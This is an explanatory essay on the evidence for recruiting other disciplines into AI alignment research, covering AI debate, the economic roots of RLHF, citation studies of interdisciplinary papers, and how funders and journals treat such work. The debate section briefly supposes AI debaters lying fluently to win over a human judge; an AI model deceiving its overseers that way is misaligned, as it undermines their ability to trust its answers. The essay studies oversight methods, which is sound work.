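# What evidence says about recruiting other disciplines into alignment research

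## Why alignment researchers wanted other disciplines

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Machine-learning researchers do most of it, and they have repeatedly asked philosophers, economists, psychologists and others for help. In one of the most detailed requests, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI argued that some of the main uncertainties in alignment concern people rather than machines, and that a background in machine learning is not enough to resolve them.

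"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" starts from a common plan for giving an AI system human values, which is to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and optimise the system to score well on that model. The plan depends on the quality of the answers, but people have limited knowledge, reason with biases, and respond differently to different wordings. For example, including the word "morally" in a question can change people's judgments of how wrong an action is (OpenAI, 2019).

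Irving and Askell focused on a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that, between strong debaters, the honest one will win because it can point out errors the judge would have missed alone. A biased judge might instead reward persuasive falsehoods. Language models can now sustain such an argument in ordinary language, but in 2019 they could not, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play all three roles to see whether the winning strategy was an honest one.

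Alignment researchers had already tried debate with human judges informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. Each could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater won most of the time. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge misunderstood it and believed the liar. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions, and every judge identified the honest side.

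Irving and Askell wanted specialists to turn such games into proper experiments, and listed seven things to find out:

- how well untrained people judge debates
- whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones
- whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another
- whether training improves it
- which kinds of question people answer best
- whether restrictions on the debaters make judging easier
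- how groups should judge together

They named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, along with the related fields of neuroscience and law. They wanted to work with researchers from these fields as well as use their findings. They wrote that their lack of experience outside machine learning kept them from specifying all the experiments they needed. OpenAI announced that it would hire social scientists to work on the problem full time.

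### What alignment research borrowed

Alignment is one part of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the larger field should be defined as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) grouped alignment articles into five clusters by the similarity of their text. One cluster covers agents that act in an environment, and another covers tools, such as language models, that turn an input into an output. The other three cover human values, governance, and the field's formal and conceptual foundations, where alignment research began.

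Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that matters most for what follows, to turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant that people find helpful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, the model writes several answers to a prompt and people say which they prefer. Next, a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and gives any answer a numerical score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, the difference between two summaries' scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. If the difference is 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement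 learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Developers now continually update the preference data, reward models and safety policies, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A language model can also replace the people who compare answers, which makes it easier to collect many comparisons but can pass on that model's biases.

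Much of RLHF came from outside computer science. Casper and colleagues trace it to revealed preference theory, the economists' idea that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) adds decision theory and control theory. Decision theory includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on when a single number can represent a person's preferences. In control theory, engineers working on analogue circuits in 1960 devised a way to add up future reward. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts its history of preferences with Aristotle. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace the field's wider concerns to technology ethics, safety engineering and the social study of science, and to writing by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky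 on the danger that advanced AI might pose to human survival.

Economics may have influenced practice more than any other discipline. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), alignment research has no worked-out theory of human values and has tacitly borrowed one from economics, so a system can learn only values that utility theory can express. The paper ends with an invitation to researchers from a wider range of disciplines.

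### Importing an idea and recruiting a person

Machine-learning researchers took revealed preference theory from economics. The US National Academies' *The Drivers of Interdisciplinary Research* calls this "borrowing", the use of one discipline's methods, skills or theories in another. In multidisciplinary research, two or more disciplines make separate contributions, as when archaeologists bring in a geologist to support a dig. Interdisciplinary research integrates methods, data or concepts from two or more disciplines in one piece of work. A report on debate with one chapter by a psychologist and another by an engineer would be multidisciplinary. An experiment they designed together, in which the psychology determined how the engineer trained the debaters, would be interdisciplinary.

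The definition in *Interdisciplinary research* states explicitly that integration does not require a team. The National Academies give the example of Einstein, who went outside physics and used Riemann's geometry to describe general relativity. Alignment research can therefore import ideas and recruit people separately. Alignment researchers import an idea when they learn a theory or method from another field and apply it themselves. They recruit a person when someone trained in that field comes to do alignment work, alone or in collaboration.

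Importing ideas from another discipline mostly takes reading time. Recruiting its researchers requires a salary or a grant, and the recruits have to leave an earlier line of work, which tends to lower the impact of what they publish (the "pivot penalty").

### The argument for recruitment

The argument for recruiting people from a given discipline has four premises:

1. The discipline holds knowledge that is relevant to alignment.
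2. The knowledge survives the move to AI systems.
3. The discipline's own specialists apply it better than alignment researchers who read its literature.
4. Alignment researchers and AI developers notice the result and use it.

The case for recruitment depends on all four premises. Alignment researchers can use another discipline's ideas even if its specialists would have no advantage in applying them, so evidence that a discipline has helped alignment is not by itself evidence for hiring its members. Moderate doubts about the premises also add up. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

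Arguments that other disciplines are relevant to alignment are often broad. In *Cross-disciplinary insights into alignment in humans and machines*, a December 2024 tutorial at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that economics, law, political science and the theory of cultural evolution have worked for decades or centuries on how to align individuals with the well-being of others. Regulated markets, for instance, steer self-interested firms through incentives and rules, whereas RLHF tries to build a set of preferences into the system itself. But a discipline can study the right subject and still lack the answer that alignment researchers need. Suppose a team wants to train a system to do what is objectively good. A philosopher could explain the literature perfectly, and the team could be eager to use it, but Irving and Askell note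 that whether anything is objectively good is still disputed and that the idea is not available as a training target.

Sound knowledge about humans can also fail to transfer to AI. In the game with the photograph, the judge could ask both debaters to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. A human liar would have trouble inventing details at that speed, so the honest debater would win. Even if psychologists confirmed this finding repeatedly, it would be a poor guide to AI debaters that lie fluently. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) applies social psychology and sociology to groups of AI agents, and similarly warns that mechanisms drawn from the study of human behaviour may not carry over directly.

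Even where another discipline's knowledge would apply to alignment, someone has to put it into a usable form. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, identifies translation between domains as the main barrier to cooperation. For political theory, the forum post *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* identifies the difficulty as formalisation, a skill it describes as in very short supply in universities.

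RLHF is the best short example of specialists proving unnecessary. Machine-learning researchers alone turned a relevant idea from economics into a working method that developers widely adopted. This is not unusual. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reports that teams made up only of computer scientists now dominate technical AI research with social aims, though the finding doesn't show whether mixed teams would do it better.

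Specialists from other disciplines might catch problems that alignment researchers would miss. Bo and colleagues recall that explainable AI researchers built tools on the assumption that people work better with a model when they can see the reasons for its outputs. Experiments with users later showed that explanations can make people rely on a model too much and make worse decisions. A specialist in human experiments would probably have wanted to test the assumption first. Researchers who borrow ideas from economics might also miss cautions from within that field. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's.

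The remaining risk is that a study could be relevant, transferable and expertly done, and the field could still ignore it. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Across disciplines, respondents valued research with human participants more than they practised it. Technical researchers favoured human methods over computational ones by a smaller margin than those who study AI in its social setting, and they collaborated across disciplines least often. One interviewee described the difficulty of defending a careful study of ten people in a field with "an obsession with scaling". The survey is only suggestive on this point, because most of its respondents came through a single conference and many work on questions other than alignment.

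### Four ways to judge the results

Four outcomes make it possible to compare disciplines:

- **Work produced** is the alignment research that people from the discipline have written or carried out.
- **Uptake** is use of the discipline's results by alignment researchers or AI developers, beyond a passing citation.
- **Change in practice** is a difference in how developers train or test systems.
- **Careers sustained** means that recruits still have paid work in alignment after a first grant or fellowship ends.

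Influencing AI developers and creating careers for researchers can happen separately. Revealed preference theory helped change how developers train nearly every major language model without creating a career path for economists. A fellowship, by contrast, could keep people employed for years on papers that no developer uses.

The obstacles are partly practical. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents rated lack of time (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4) and lack of funding (2.3) as the largest barriers to research with human participants. One interviewee lost a major grant and with it a planned study that would have cost $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Career impact averaged only 0.93, but the interviews suggest that it is a larger barrier for some junior researchers, who depend on their supervisors. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about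 benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn" social questions into what would look like an ordinary AI thesis.

Citations are easier to count than any of this, but they measure it imperfectly because much alignment work appears outside journals. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues assembled a collection of 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Those figures exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because the collection missed many recent preprints. Theoretical research tended to appear on the forum and applied research on arXiv, so citation databases probably undercount philosophers more than engineers. Reviews of the field have the same problem. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, covers only peer-reviewed research, so it leaves out preprints and forum posts.

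Borrowed ideas are even harder to count. The National Academies observe that extensive borrowing can obscure where a technique came from. For example, a team that trains a chatbot on human comparisons relies on revealed preference theory even if its paper doesn't cite an economist.

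## How mixing disciplines affects citations and output

Citations are an imperfect record of alignment work, but most of the general evidence on interdisciplinary research relies on them. Some researchers report that papers combining several disciplines receive more citations than other papers, and some report that they receive fewer. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how researchers measure the mixture of disciplines and how many years they wait before counting citations.

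### Measuring the mixture

Researchers usually start by sorting a paper's references by discipline. The spread of disciplines is called the paper's knowledge-base interdisciplinarity, and it has three aspects. Variety is the number of disciplines the paper draws on, balance is how evenly it draws on them, and disparity is how different they are from each other.

A paper on RLHF that cites 40 works in machine learning and 10 in economics has a variety of two and a fairly low balance. Its disparity is the distance between machine learning and economics, which researchers estimate from the wider literature. The distance is close to 0 if papers often cite the two disciplines together and close to 1 if they almost never do.

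The Rao-Stirling index combines the three aspects into one number:

$$RS = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of references in disciplines $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the distance between machine learning and economics is 0.8. The RLHF paper, with 80% of its references in one and 20% in the other, scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.256. If its references were split equally, it would score 0.4. A paper with references split equally between machine learning and statistics, which are 0.2 apart, would score 0.1.

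Very different papers can have the same score. An even split between two disciplines at a distance of 0.512 also gives 0.256, so a study that uses only the index cannot show which aspect made the difference. Researchers still use the index widely. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) uses it because it covers all three aspects at once. *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) leaves it out because it loses detail and largely tracks disparity.

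All of these measures treat a reference as a sign that the authors used the source, which often overstates their use of it. According to *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), authors engage more deeply with sources from their own discipline than from others. They are also more likely to cite outside sources to define a term or support a claim. An alignment paper could therefore score highly on these measures by citing several philosophers in its introduction without using any of their arguments.

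### Citations after three years and after thirteen

Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, examined variety, balance and disparity separately. They calculated seven measures of interdisciplinarity for each of 646,669 journal articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. Factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, reduced the seven to three factors that matched these aspects.

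Wang and colleagues then compared articles within the same journal. They held constant the numbers of authors, pages and references, and whether the authors came from more than one country. Their estimates for an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) are:

| Aspect | Citations in the first 3 years | Citations over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | −1.3% | +1.5% |
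| Balance | no clear change | −2.5% |
| Disparity | −2.4% | +5.8% |

Papers that drew on more disciplines, or on more distant ones, were cited less at first but more in the long run. Papers that drew evenly on their disciplines were cited about as often as others at first, but less later. These effects are small. For an article with 12 citations, the median in the sample, an extra 5.8% is less than one citation. When Wang and colleagues put all three aspects into one model, only disparity, the distance between disciplines, still had a long-term effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

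The result for balance suggests that the most successful papers have a core discipline and borrow from others. Wang and colleagues gave two possible reasons. Papers that draw equally on two disciplines may fail to integrate them into something useful, or they may be good but go unrecognised by readers trained in only one. Citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. For alignment, the first would be a reason to prefer machine-learning papers with a little economics in them, whereas the second implies that the field would overlook good work that is half economics.

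Fontana and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, which removes lasting differences in ability and reputation. They studied 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida and counted citations over five years. Variety again went with more citations and balance with fewer, but so did disparity. Their estimates imply that a paper one standard deviation above average would receive roughly 20% fewer citations in the case of balance and 5% fewer in the case of disparity. (The paper gives a 35% fall for a 10% rise in balance, but the regression used one plus the balance score, so that figure is too large.)

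Even 20% is far more than Wang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Fontana and colleagues did not hold the number of references constant. Long reference lists tend to be less balanced, and papers with long lists receive more citations anyway. When Wang and colleagues dropped the number of references from one of their models, they too found a strong negative effect of balance.

The one advantage of balanced papers in the Florida data was that their citations came from a wider range of disciplines. Papers that combined distant disciplines were cited less, and by a narrower range of disciplines.

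Studies disagree most about disparity. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este, 2015) examined four scientific fields and found, as Fontana and colleagues did, that disparity lowered citations. It also found that citations rose with each of the three aspects up to a moderate level and then fell. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) analyzed 9.2 million papers and reached the opposite conclusion about disparity. For each pair of subdisciplines, it compared the citations received by papers that cited both with the average for those papers' own subdiscipline and year. Papers that cited the closest pairs received 1.26 times the average, and papers that cited the most distant pairs received 1.72 times.

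The finding by Larivière and colleagues is weaker than its sample size suggests. Among the four most distant groups of pairs, the median hardly changed, and a few very highly cited pairs accounted for most of the rise in the average. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also point out that the study had no statistical controls and that it is hard to compare with the other studies because it measured pairs of subdisciplines instead of whole papers.

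Timing could explain part of the disagreement. In *Interdisciplinarity and impact*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis year by year for all Web of Science articles from 2006. They found that researchers need to count citations for at least 4 years to assess the effect of variety, 11 years for balance and 13 years for disparity. Composite measures such as the Rao-Stirling index need at least 5. The exact numbers depend on the database and the statistical model, but they suggest that the Florida study's five years were too few to settle the question of disparity.

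### Delayed recognition

The slow start is an example of delayed recognition, in which a paper attracts most of its attention long after publication. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied it in 16.5 million articles from 1970 to 2007 in *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*. They divided the articles into thirds by Rao-Stirling index. Average citations per year peaked 7 years after publication in the most interdisciplinary third, 5 years in the middle third and 3 years in the least interdisciplinary third.

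The difference between individual papers is smaller. The least interdisciplinary 5% took an average of 7.1 years to reach their own citation peaks, and the most interdisciplinary 5% took 8.6 years. This comparison excludes the 30% of papers with no citations or no clear peak, so it covers only successful papers and cannot show how many interdisciplinary papers fail altogether.

Interdisciplinary papers can also peak late without starting poorly. In the same data, the least interdisciplinary papers received fewer citations per year than the others over the first decade. Wang and colleagues found an early disadvantage for interdisciplinary papers, but they compared papers in the same journal with reference lists of the same length. Earlier work is also divided. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, Zhang, Sun, Jiang and Huang (2021) found that interdisciplinary papers had an advantage at every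 age, and Wang (2013) argued that multidisciplinary papers attract citations faster than papers in traditional disciplines. The evidence for a later peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for fewer early citations.

The delay varies by field. Highly interdisciplinary papers took 29% longer to peak than less interdisciplinary ones in biology and 22% longer in physics, but only 7% longer in chemistry and 3% longer in medicine. Zhang and colleagues focused on these four fields because they are the largest in the database. The figures are at best a rough guide to other fields, such as computer science or philosophy.

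Part of the explanation is that ideas spread slowly between disciplines. Citations from other fields took longer to arrive than citations from a paper's own field. Interdisciplinary papers also received fewer citations from their own field, and those came later. The delay persisted even when prominent scientists published in prestigious journals, so unknown authors and minor journals do not explain it. It was shorter for large teams and for papers that also contained many conventional combinations of sources. This fits the finding about balance, since readers seem to recognise unfamiliar material sooner when most of the paper is familiar to them.

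### Fewer papers

Interdisciplinary research can also reduce how much a scientist publishes. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015) studied 854 scientists at 52 US research centres with links to industry, along with about 32,000 of their articles. It scored each article with a version of the Rao-Stirling index and averaged the scores for each scientist. Its model predicts 24 papers and 297 citations for a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations at the 20th percentile.

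Interdisciplinary scientists publish less, which makes them less visible and lowers their citations. When Leahey and colleagues included this indirect effect, the total effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. Citations were also less predictable, with more highly cited papers and more that few people cited.

Leahey and colleagues found that the same scientist published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, which suggests that the lower output isn't simply due to less productive people preferring such work. The drop came from combining distant disciplines within a single paper. Scientists who drew on many disciplines, however far apart, published more than others, as did those who worked in several disciplines but kept them in separate papers. An economist who wrote some papers on economics and others on machine learning might therefore avoid much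 of the drop, but would also do less of the integration that alignment researchers hope for.

Leahey and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the time was lost. Several results pointed to the research itself:

- Scientists who had worked with the same co-authors before lost less output.
- In a survey covering 68 recent papers, interdisciplinary teams reported less clear communication and more trouble generating ideas, though these differences were only marginally significant.
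- Scholars who had trained in a second field after getting tenure said in interviews that their papers took longer because they had to think through two disciplines' concerns.

There is little sign that peer review delays interdisciplinary papers. Across 711 articles in two journals, more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer under review. Among 220 working papers, those that journals eventually published were somewhat more interdisciplinary than those that remained unpublished. In a 2017 summary, Leahey concluded that the largest hurdle was planning, coordinating and carrying out the research.

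The evidence that interdisciplinary work is harder to do is fairly convincing, but the evidence that peer review does it no harm is weak. The review times came only from accepted articles, and the working papers came from only 63 authors. The people sampled had already published and were older and more productive than scientists in general, so the sample cannot show what happens to someone who tries interdisciplinary work early in their career and never publishes it.

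The loss of output was close to zero in fields where interdisciplinary research was common, such as the life sciences, and larger in fields where it was rarer, such as electrical engineering. Leahey and colleagues suggest that in fields where such research is common, researchers may be better trained for it or reviewers more sympathetic to it. If so, an alignment programme could reduce the loss by teaching recruits the second discipline and keeping teams together.

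Mixing disciplines may also lower pay. In a subsample of the Florida researchers, those who cited more disciplines earned less than others at the same career stage. This is only a correlation, and pay may differ between disciplines.

### Is there a citation penalty?

Whether interdisciplinary research carries a "citation penalty" depends first on how interdisciplinarity is measured. In a single set of articles from 2001, Wang and colleagues found that citations rose steadily with the number of disciplines in the reference list, but rose and then fell as the share of references from outside the paper's own discipline increased. Balance among disciplines, taken alone, showed no relationship with citations once they held the number of references constant.

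Some studies measure the mixing of disciplines without using papers' references. According to Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, Levitt and Thelwall (2008) found that in some natural sciences, articles in journals that belonged to more than one discipline received about half as many citations as articles in single-discipline journals. They found no such relationship in the social sciences. *Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) classifies papers by their authors and finds that mixed teams received more citations regardless of team size. That study is more relevant to recruiting, but it covers only one field, research on reusing materials and reducing waste.

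The link between interdisciplinarity and citations depends on the field because some disciplines cite much more than others. A paper that cites a discipline with long reference lists has a better chance of being cited by it. Liu's *Interdisciplinarity and Citation Impact* summarises a finding by Larivière and Gingras (2010) that interdisciplinarity was associated with more citations in disciplines that cite little and fewer in disciplines that cite heavily.

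Larivière and colleagues found that, for 44.5% of the pairs that included a humanities subdiscipline, papers citing both subdisciplines received more citations than the average for one and fewer than the average for the other. In these pairs, it was usually the humanities average that the papers beat. A philosopher's paper on alignment could therefore be a success by the standards of philosophy and a failure by those of computer science, with the same number of citations.

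The evidence best supports a narrow citation penalty for mixing disciplines. Papers that draw on more disciplines, or on more distant ones, receive slightly fewer citations than similar papers in the same journal in their first three years, but more over 13 years. Only papers that draw evenly on their disciplines have a lasting disadvantage, and its size depends heavily on which factors the researchers control for.

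### What a three-year evaluation would miss

None of these studies covered alignment, so applying their findings to alignment programmes requires inference. If a funder brought philosophers and economists into alignment and counted their papers and citations after three years, a paper from the second year would have had only a year to attract citations, and even the earliest papers would probably be well short of their citation peak. The recruits would also have published less than colleagues who had stayed within one discipline. The evaluation would tend to undervalue work that joined distant disciplines and would miss papers whose influence came late. It could also overvalue papers that draw evenly on several disciplines, because their disadvantage takes longer to appear.

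The funder could not use delayed recognition to excuse every poor result. A difference of 2.4% is too small to explain why nobody had cited a programme's papers, and too small to detect in a programme with only 30 papers. Alignment researchers' preprints and forum posts may also reach readers faster than the journal articles in these studies. Late recognition is also a problem in itself, because by then developers may be training different kinds of system. A funder could learn more after three years by asking whether any alignment researcher or developer had used the work.

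## How reviewers and funders judge work that crosses disciplines

Citation studies cover only published work, so they cannot show how many interdisciplinary projects fail before publication. Records that include rejected work give a better idea. In one large national grant scheme, interdisciplinary proposals succeeded less often than others. Journals seem to treat interdisciplinary papers almost the same as others, but panels that decide who enters a discipline can be much harder on interdisciplinary researchers.

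### Grant proposals in Australia

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme funds basic research in every discipline through a single annual competition, and about 15–20% of proposals succeed.

Applicants had to assign each project one or more of 1,238 codes for fields of research and give each code a percentage. The codes form a tree in which phylogeny, for example, belongs to evolutionary biology, which belongs to the biological sciences. Bromham and colleagues measured how widely each project spread across this tree, using a formula ecologists use to measure the diversity of species in an area. The score, which they call interdisciplinary distance, is higher when the percentages are more even and when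 the fields are farther apart in the tree. It ranges from 0 for a project in a single field to 1 for an even split between fields that are as far apart as possible. A project in biology and art therefore scores higher than one in biochemistry and genetics with the same percentages.

Proposals with a greater distance were less likely to succeed. The fitted line is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.355 - 0.403\,D$$

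where $p$ is the probability of funding and $D$ is the distance. At a distance of 0, this gives $p = 1/(1+e^{1.355})$, or about 20.5%. The probability is 17.4% at a distance of 0.5 and 14.7% at a distance of 1. The most interdisciplinary proposals were therefore just over a quarter less likely to win funding than those in a single field.

Bromham and colleagues found that mixing fields in a proposal was associated with lower success in nearly every field. Differences in success rates between fields probably don't explain this. If a mixed proposal simply had the average chances of the fields it combined, mixing would have helped applicants from fields with low success rates and hurt only those from fields with high ones. The pattern also held when they took account of the year, the number of codes, the main field and the type of university.

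The number of people on a project mattered much less. Proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better, and the number of investigators was almost uncorrelated with distance (0.09). The penalty applied to the project's subject matter. Bromham and colleagues did not measure the investigators' own disciplines, so their result provides little evidence about how reviewers treat mixed teams.

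### Poor reviewing or weaker proposals

One explanation from Bromham and colleagues is that funders may send interdisciplinary proposals to reviewers who can judge only part of the project, and an unfamiliar combination of disciplines may be harder to justify to those reviewers. Another is that the proposals may be weaker on average. Researchers from different disciplines need time to develop a shared language, and their plans may be less focused. Interdisciplinary researchers may also have published less, as Leahey and colleagues found, which would lower their chances with funders that count papers.

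Either explanation would produce the same downward trend. The Australian data included each proposal's fields, investigators, university and outcome, but no measure of quality apart from the funder's own decision. Rejected projects also usually leave no results that could show whether the funder was right.

Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, tried to separate the two explanations at the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They compared the characteristics that predicted a grant with those that predicted good performance afterwards. If a characteristic lowers a team's chance of a grant by more than the team's later performance justifies, the funder is biased against that characteristic. They concluded that the council was biased against diverse teams, including teams whose members differed in knowledge,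 skills and education. This finding is closer to recruitment than the Australian one because it concerns the people on a project.

*Partial and particularistic* (Oxley, 2025) suggests how such a bias could arise, based on observing panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewing their members. Individual reviewers tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to favour work that resembled their own. Discussion could reinforce these tendencies. Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, adds that a reviewer from one discipline may be unable to judge how a project plans to integrate several. Adding a philosopher to a panel of computer scientists would not necessarily fix this, because each reviewer might assess only the part they know.

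A different review process may remove the disadvantage. *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* (Seeber, 2022) describes a study of COST, a European programme that funds research networks. COST puts all proposals into one pool instead of dividing them among disciplinary panels, and it picks reviewers by matching their expertise to up to five research areas named by the applicants. Under this system, a proposal's interdisciplinarity had no effect on its score. But COST also differs from the Australian scheme in that it funds networks, where reviewers may see a range of disciplines as a strength. Seeber leaves open whether the result would hold for small teams or national schemes.

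### The Australian funder's reply

In 2017 an Australian senator asked the Australian Research Council what it had done about the findings. In its written reply, *Interdisciplinary projects*, the council said that applicants could now declare on the form that their proposal was interdisciplinary, and that it had begun to recruit some assessors with interdisciplinary expertise. It reported that 18.5% of self-declared interdisciplinary proposals had succeeded in 2017, compared with 18.7% of all proposals.

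These figures are not comparable with those of Bromham and colleagues, so they don't show that the penalty had disappeared. The earlier study measured how far apart a proposal's fields were, whereas the council counted every proposal whose applicants ticked a box to declare it interdisciplinary. Applicants had done so for 59% of the projects it funded in 2017. A group that large probably included many projects in neighbouring fields, for which the earlier study would predict little or no penalty. Applicants may also have ticked the box because the council had just published a statement of support for interdisciplinary research.

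The comparison with "all proposals" also understates the difference, because that group includes the interdisciplinary ones. The council's figures imply a success rate of about 19.0% for the remaining proposals, so the gap was roughly half a percentage point. If the self-declared proposals had an average distance 0.3 greater than the rest, the fitted line from 2010–2014 would predict a gap of a little under 2 points. The reply doesn't show whether the penalty had shrunk or the box had captured proposals that mixed disciplines less. The council's figures also cover all its funding schemes, not only the Discovery Programme, and aren't adjusted for field or university.

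Bromham and colleagues had also searched proposal titles and summaries for words such as "interdisciplinary", which is closer to self-declaration. Proposals containing these words succeeded less often. Putting the word in a title is probably a stronger commitment than ticking a box, so this result doesn't resolve the question either. A fair test would apply the original distance score to proposals submitted after the changes.

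The UK has since tried a more extensive change. UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026) covers a scheme with its own college of assessors, whose members were trained to serve on its panels.

### Funding over a career

A lower success rate for each proposal doesn't necessarily mean less money over a career. Seven UK research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, awarded 44,419 grants between 2006 and 2018. Cross-council researchers, who won grants from two or more councils, are a rough stand-in for interdisciplinary researchers, because the group also includes people who ran separate projects in separate disciplines.

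Cross-council researchers are more common at the best-funded universities, so a fair comparison needs people with similar records. In 958 matched pairs, the two researchers had similar numbers of grants, similar university funding, and grants of similar average value, length and team size. The cross-council researchers published about as many papers per project as the others, but those papers received fewer citations within five years. Since citations to interdisciplinary papers tend to peak late, five years may be too short to judge them.

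Cross-council researchers' funding, however, grew faster. In a second set of 709 pairs, the two researchers in each pair had similar grants and publication records in 2006–2010. Over the next eight years, the cross-council researchers won more and larger grants than their counterparts.

This comparison includes only people who had already succeeded. Most UK schemes require the lead researcher to have a permanent post, and researchers had to win at least two grants to count as cross-council. Anyone who tried interdisciplinary work early in their career and never found a permanent job is missing. The records also leave out rejected proposals, so cross-council researchers may have won more grants by applying more often, even if each application was less likely to succeed. The result is therefore encouraging for an economics professor who adds alignment to an established research programme, but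 much weaker evidence for a new graduate deciding whether to leave economics.

### What journals accept

Reviewers of a finished paper can see the results, so they may be less wary of an unusual combination of disciplines than reviewers of a proposal are. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) studied 128,950 papers submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing from 2018 to 2022. The data included rejected papers, which most earlier studies could not observe.

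They measured two kinds of interdisciplinarity. Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity depends on a paper's references, while topic interdisciplinarity is the spread of disciplines in what the paper is about, estimated from its title and abstract. For both, they used software to assign papers to 19 broad fields, then scored the mix of fields with a formula equivalent to the Rao-Stirling index.

A paper's topic can be much broader or narrower than the range of fields it cites. For example, a paper on making reward models more accurate has a narrow topic even if it cites economists and psychologists, while one framed as a contribution to both machine learning and moral philosophy has a broad topic even if nearly all its references are to machine learning.

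Journals responded to the two in opposite ways:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Chance of a favourable review | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity | +0.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Topic interdisciplinarity | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |

Neither estimate controls for the other kind of interdisciplinarity. Papers with broad topics also tend to have broad references (correlation 0.56), so each effect partly hides the other. When Xiang and colleagues included both in one model, the coefficients implied that acceptance rises by about 2 points with broader references and falls by about 2 points with broader topics.

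Broad references can make up for a broad topic. Xiang and colleagues' final model implies that a paper with average references and a topic one standard deviation broader than average is about 2 percentage points less likely to be accepted than an average paper. If its references are also one standard deviation broader, it is about 1 point more likely to be accepted than the average paper. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a question spanning several disciplines may need equally broad evidence. Another possibility is that editors send such papers to reviewers from several disciplines, who each look for their own literature in the references.

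Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, were more likely to accept papers with either kind of interdisciplinarity. In single-discipline journals, both kinds were associated with lower acceptance rates, although papers with broader references still received better reviews. Xiang and colleagues advise authors to cite widely regardless of the journal, which goes further than this result supports.

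These effects are all small, but the study may understate the penalty. Xiang and colleagues could score a rejected paper only if it later appeared in another journal or as a preprint, so accepted papers were 33.0% of all submissions but 53.5% of the sample. If papers with broad topics were especially likely to be rejected and then abandoned, the sample would be missing the worst cases. The journals mainly cover the physical sciences, so they publish few papers that combine distant fields such as physics and social science. A paper combining machine learning with philosophy could fare worse than these averages suggest.

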